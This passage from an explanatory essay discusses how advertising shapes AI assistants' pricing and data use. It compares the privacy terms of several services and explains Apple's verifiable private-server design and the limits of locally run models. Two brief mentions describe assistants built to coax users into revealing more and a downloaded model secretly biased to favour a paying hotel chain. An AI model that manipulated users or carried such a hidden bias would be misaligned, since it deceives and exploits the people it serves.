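They suggest several ways to test the model. If advertisers began paying more per view while computing costs, capability and competition stayed the same, subscriptions with some ads should become cheaper and those without ads more expensive. Researchers could also check whether better answers raise ad revenue per conversation by comparing users with similar needs who see similar numbers of ads. Researchers would have to track prices, usage limits, ads and people's moves between plans together to see whether companies redesign their plans as the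 model predicts. They could also split the growth in ad revenue into more users, more ads, stronger demand from advertisers and higher revenue per view, since the total alone would not show which of these was responsible.

These tests matter because Ji and colleagues cite companies' descriptions of their ad systems as support for *λ* but do not measure it. They also assume a monopoly, although someone who dislikes ChatGPT's prices can try Claude or Gemini. Finally, they predict a menu with no ad-free service at the bottom, but OpenAI lets ChatGPT's free users avoid ads if they accept fewer messages.

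In the model, privacy matters only because it makes people share less, so the model cannot show whether anyone has wronged them. But *λ* describes a version of Zuboff's extraction imperative. If *λ* is large, a company has a commercial reason to build an assistant that gets people to reveal more, and the improvement that helps users also makes them more valuable to advertisers.

### Five questions to ask about a service

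People can judge a particular service without deciding whether the theory applies to it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who pays for the service?
2. What does the company use the data for?
3. What do outsiders receive?
4. Does it cost anything to refuse?
5. Can anyone check the company's promises?

As the General Motors case showed, knowing who pays is not enough, and a company's other answers help only if they are true.

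| Service | Who pays | Uses of the data | What outsiders receive | Cost of refusing | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free with ads | Advertisers, other customers and investors | Answers, ads, and training unless the person opts out | Ad reports, and whatever a click reveals | None for training; fewer messages without ads | Partly: people can see the ads but not how OpenAI chose them |
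| Paid consumer plan without ads (ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro) | The subscriber | Answers, and training unless the person refuses | No chats for sale, but a court can order disclosure | No extra charge | No |
| Business contract | The employer | Answers and safety checks, with no training by default | Some employers can read staff chats | None, since training is off by default | Partly: the customer can enforce the contract and sometimes controls storage |
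| Meta AI (policies of late 2025) | Mostly advertisers | Answers, training, and the choice of posts and ads | Ad reports, and whatever a click reveals | In the United States, giving up the assistant | No |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | The user, who buys the computer and electricity | Answers | Nothing, unless the user connects it to online tools | Nothing to refuse | Yes, for where the data goes |

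Meta AI does worst in this comparison because an American who objects to Meta's use of the chats has to stop using the assistant. Ji and colleagues note that Meta has also begun selling bundles that include more use of its most demanding AI features. Paying for one would change the answer to the first question, but not necessarily the answers to the others.

### Promises that outsiders can check

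Most privacy promises are rules that a company sets for itself. Its computers could keep or reuse a conversation even if the company promises they won't. Users still have to trust the company when their messages are encrypted, because ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way to the company, and the assistant needs the unencrypted text to answer.

Private-computing designs try to make certain uses of people's data technically impossible. In 2024, Apple published one called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built the servers to delete each request after answering it and to give its own staff no way to read it. It also publishes a record of the software the servers run, so that outside researchers can inspect it.

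The phone then has to verify that a server is running that software. A security chip in the server computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The phone compares the fingerprint with the public record and encrypts the request so that only a server with a matching fingerprint can read it. If Apple secretly installed a version that kept people's requests, the fingerprint would change and the phone would not send the server anything.

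This is much stronger than a sentence in a privacy policy, but it still requires some trust. The software may contain a mistake that nobody has found, and someone with physical access to the server might get around the chip's protections. Most users will also have to rely on researchers to inspect the software.

Sealed servers prevent a company from keeping or reading requests, so it cannot train on them or use them for advertising. This also makes safety monitoring harder, because the company cannot look back through requests for signs of an attack. Anthropic gave this reason for storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days.

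Running a model at home avoids the company's servers. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained values so that anyone can download and run them. A user can disconnect the computer from the internet and confirm that the assistant still works. No conversation can leave the machine while it is offline. But the most capable open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so most people would have to use a weaker one. If they connect it to a search engine or a shop, those services will receive whatever it sends.

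A model that runs locally can keep a conversation private and still be biased. If a hotel chain had paid the developer to make the model favour its hotels, the downloaded model would contain that bias, and disconnecting the computer from the internet would not reveal it.
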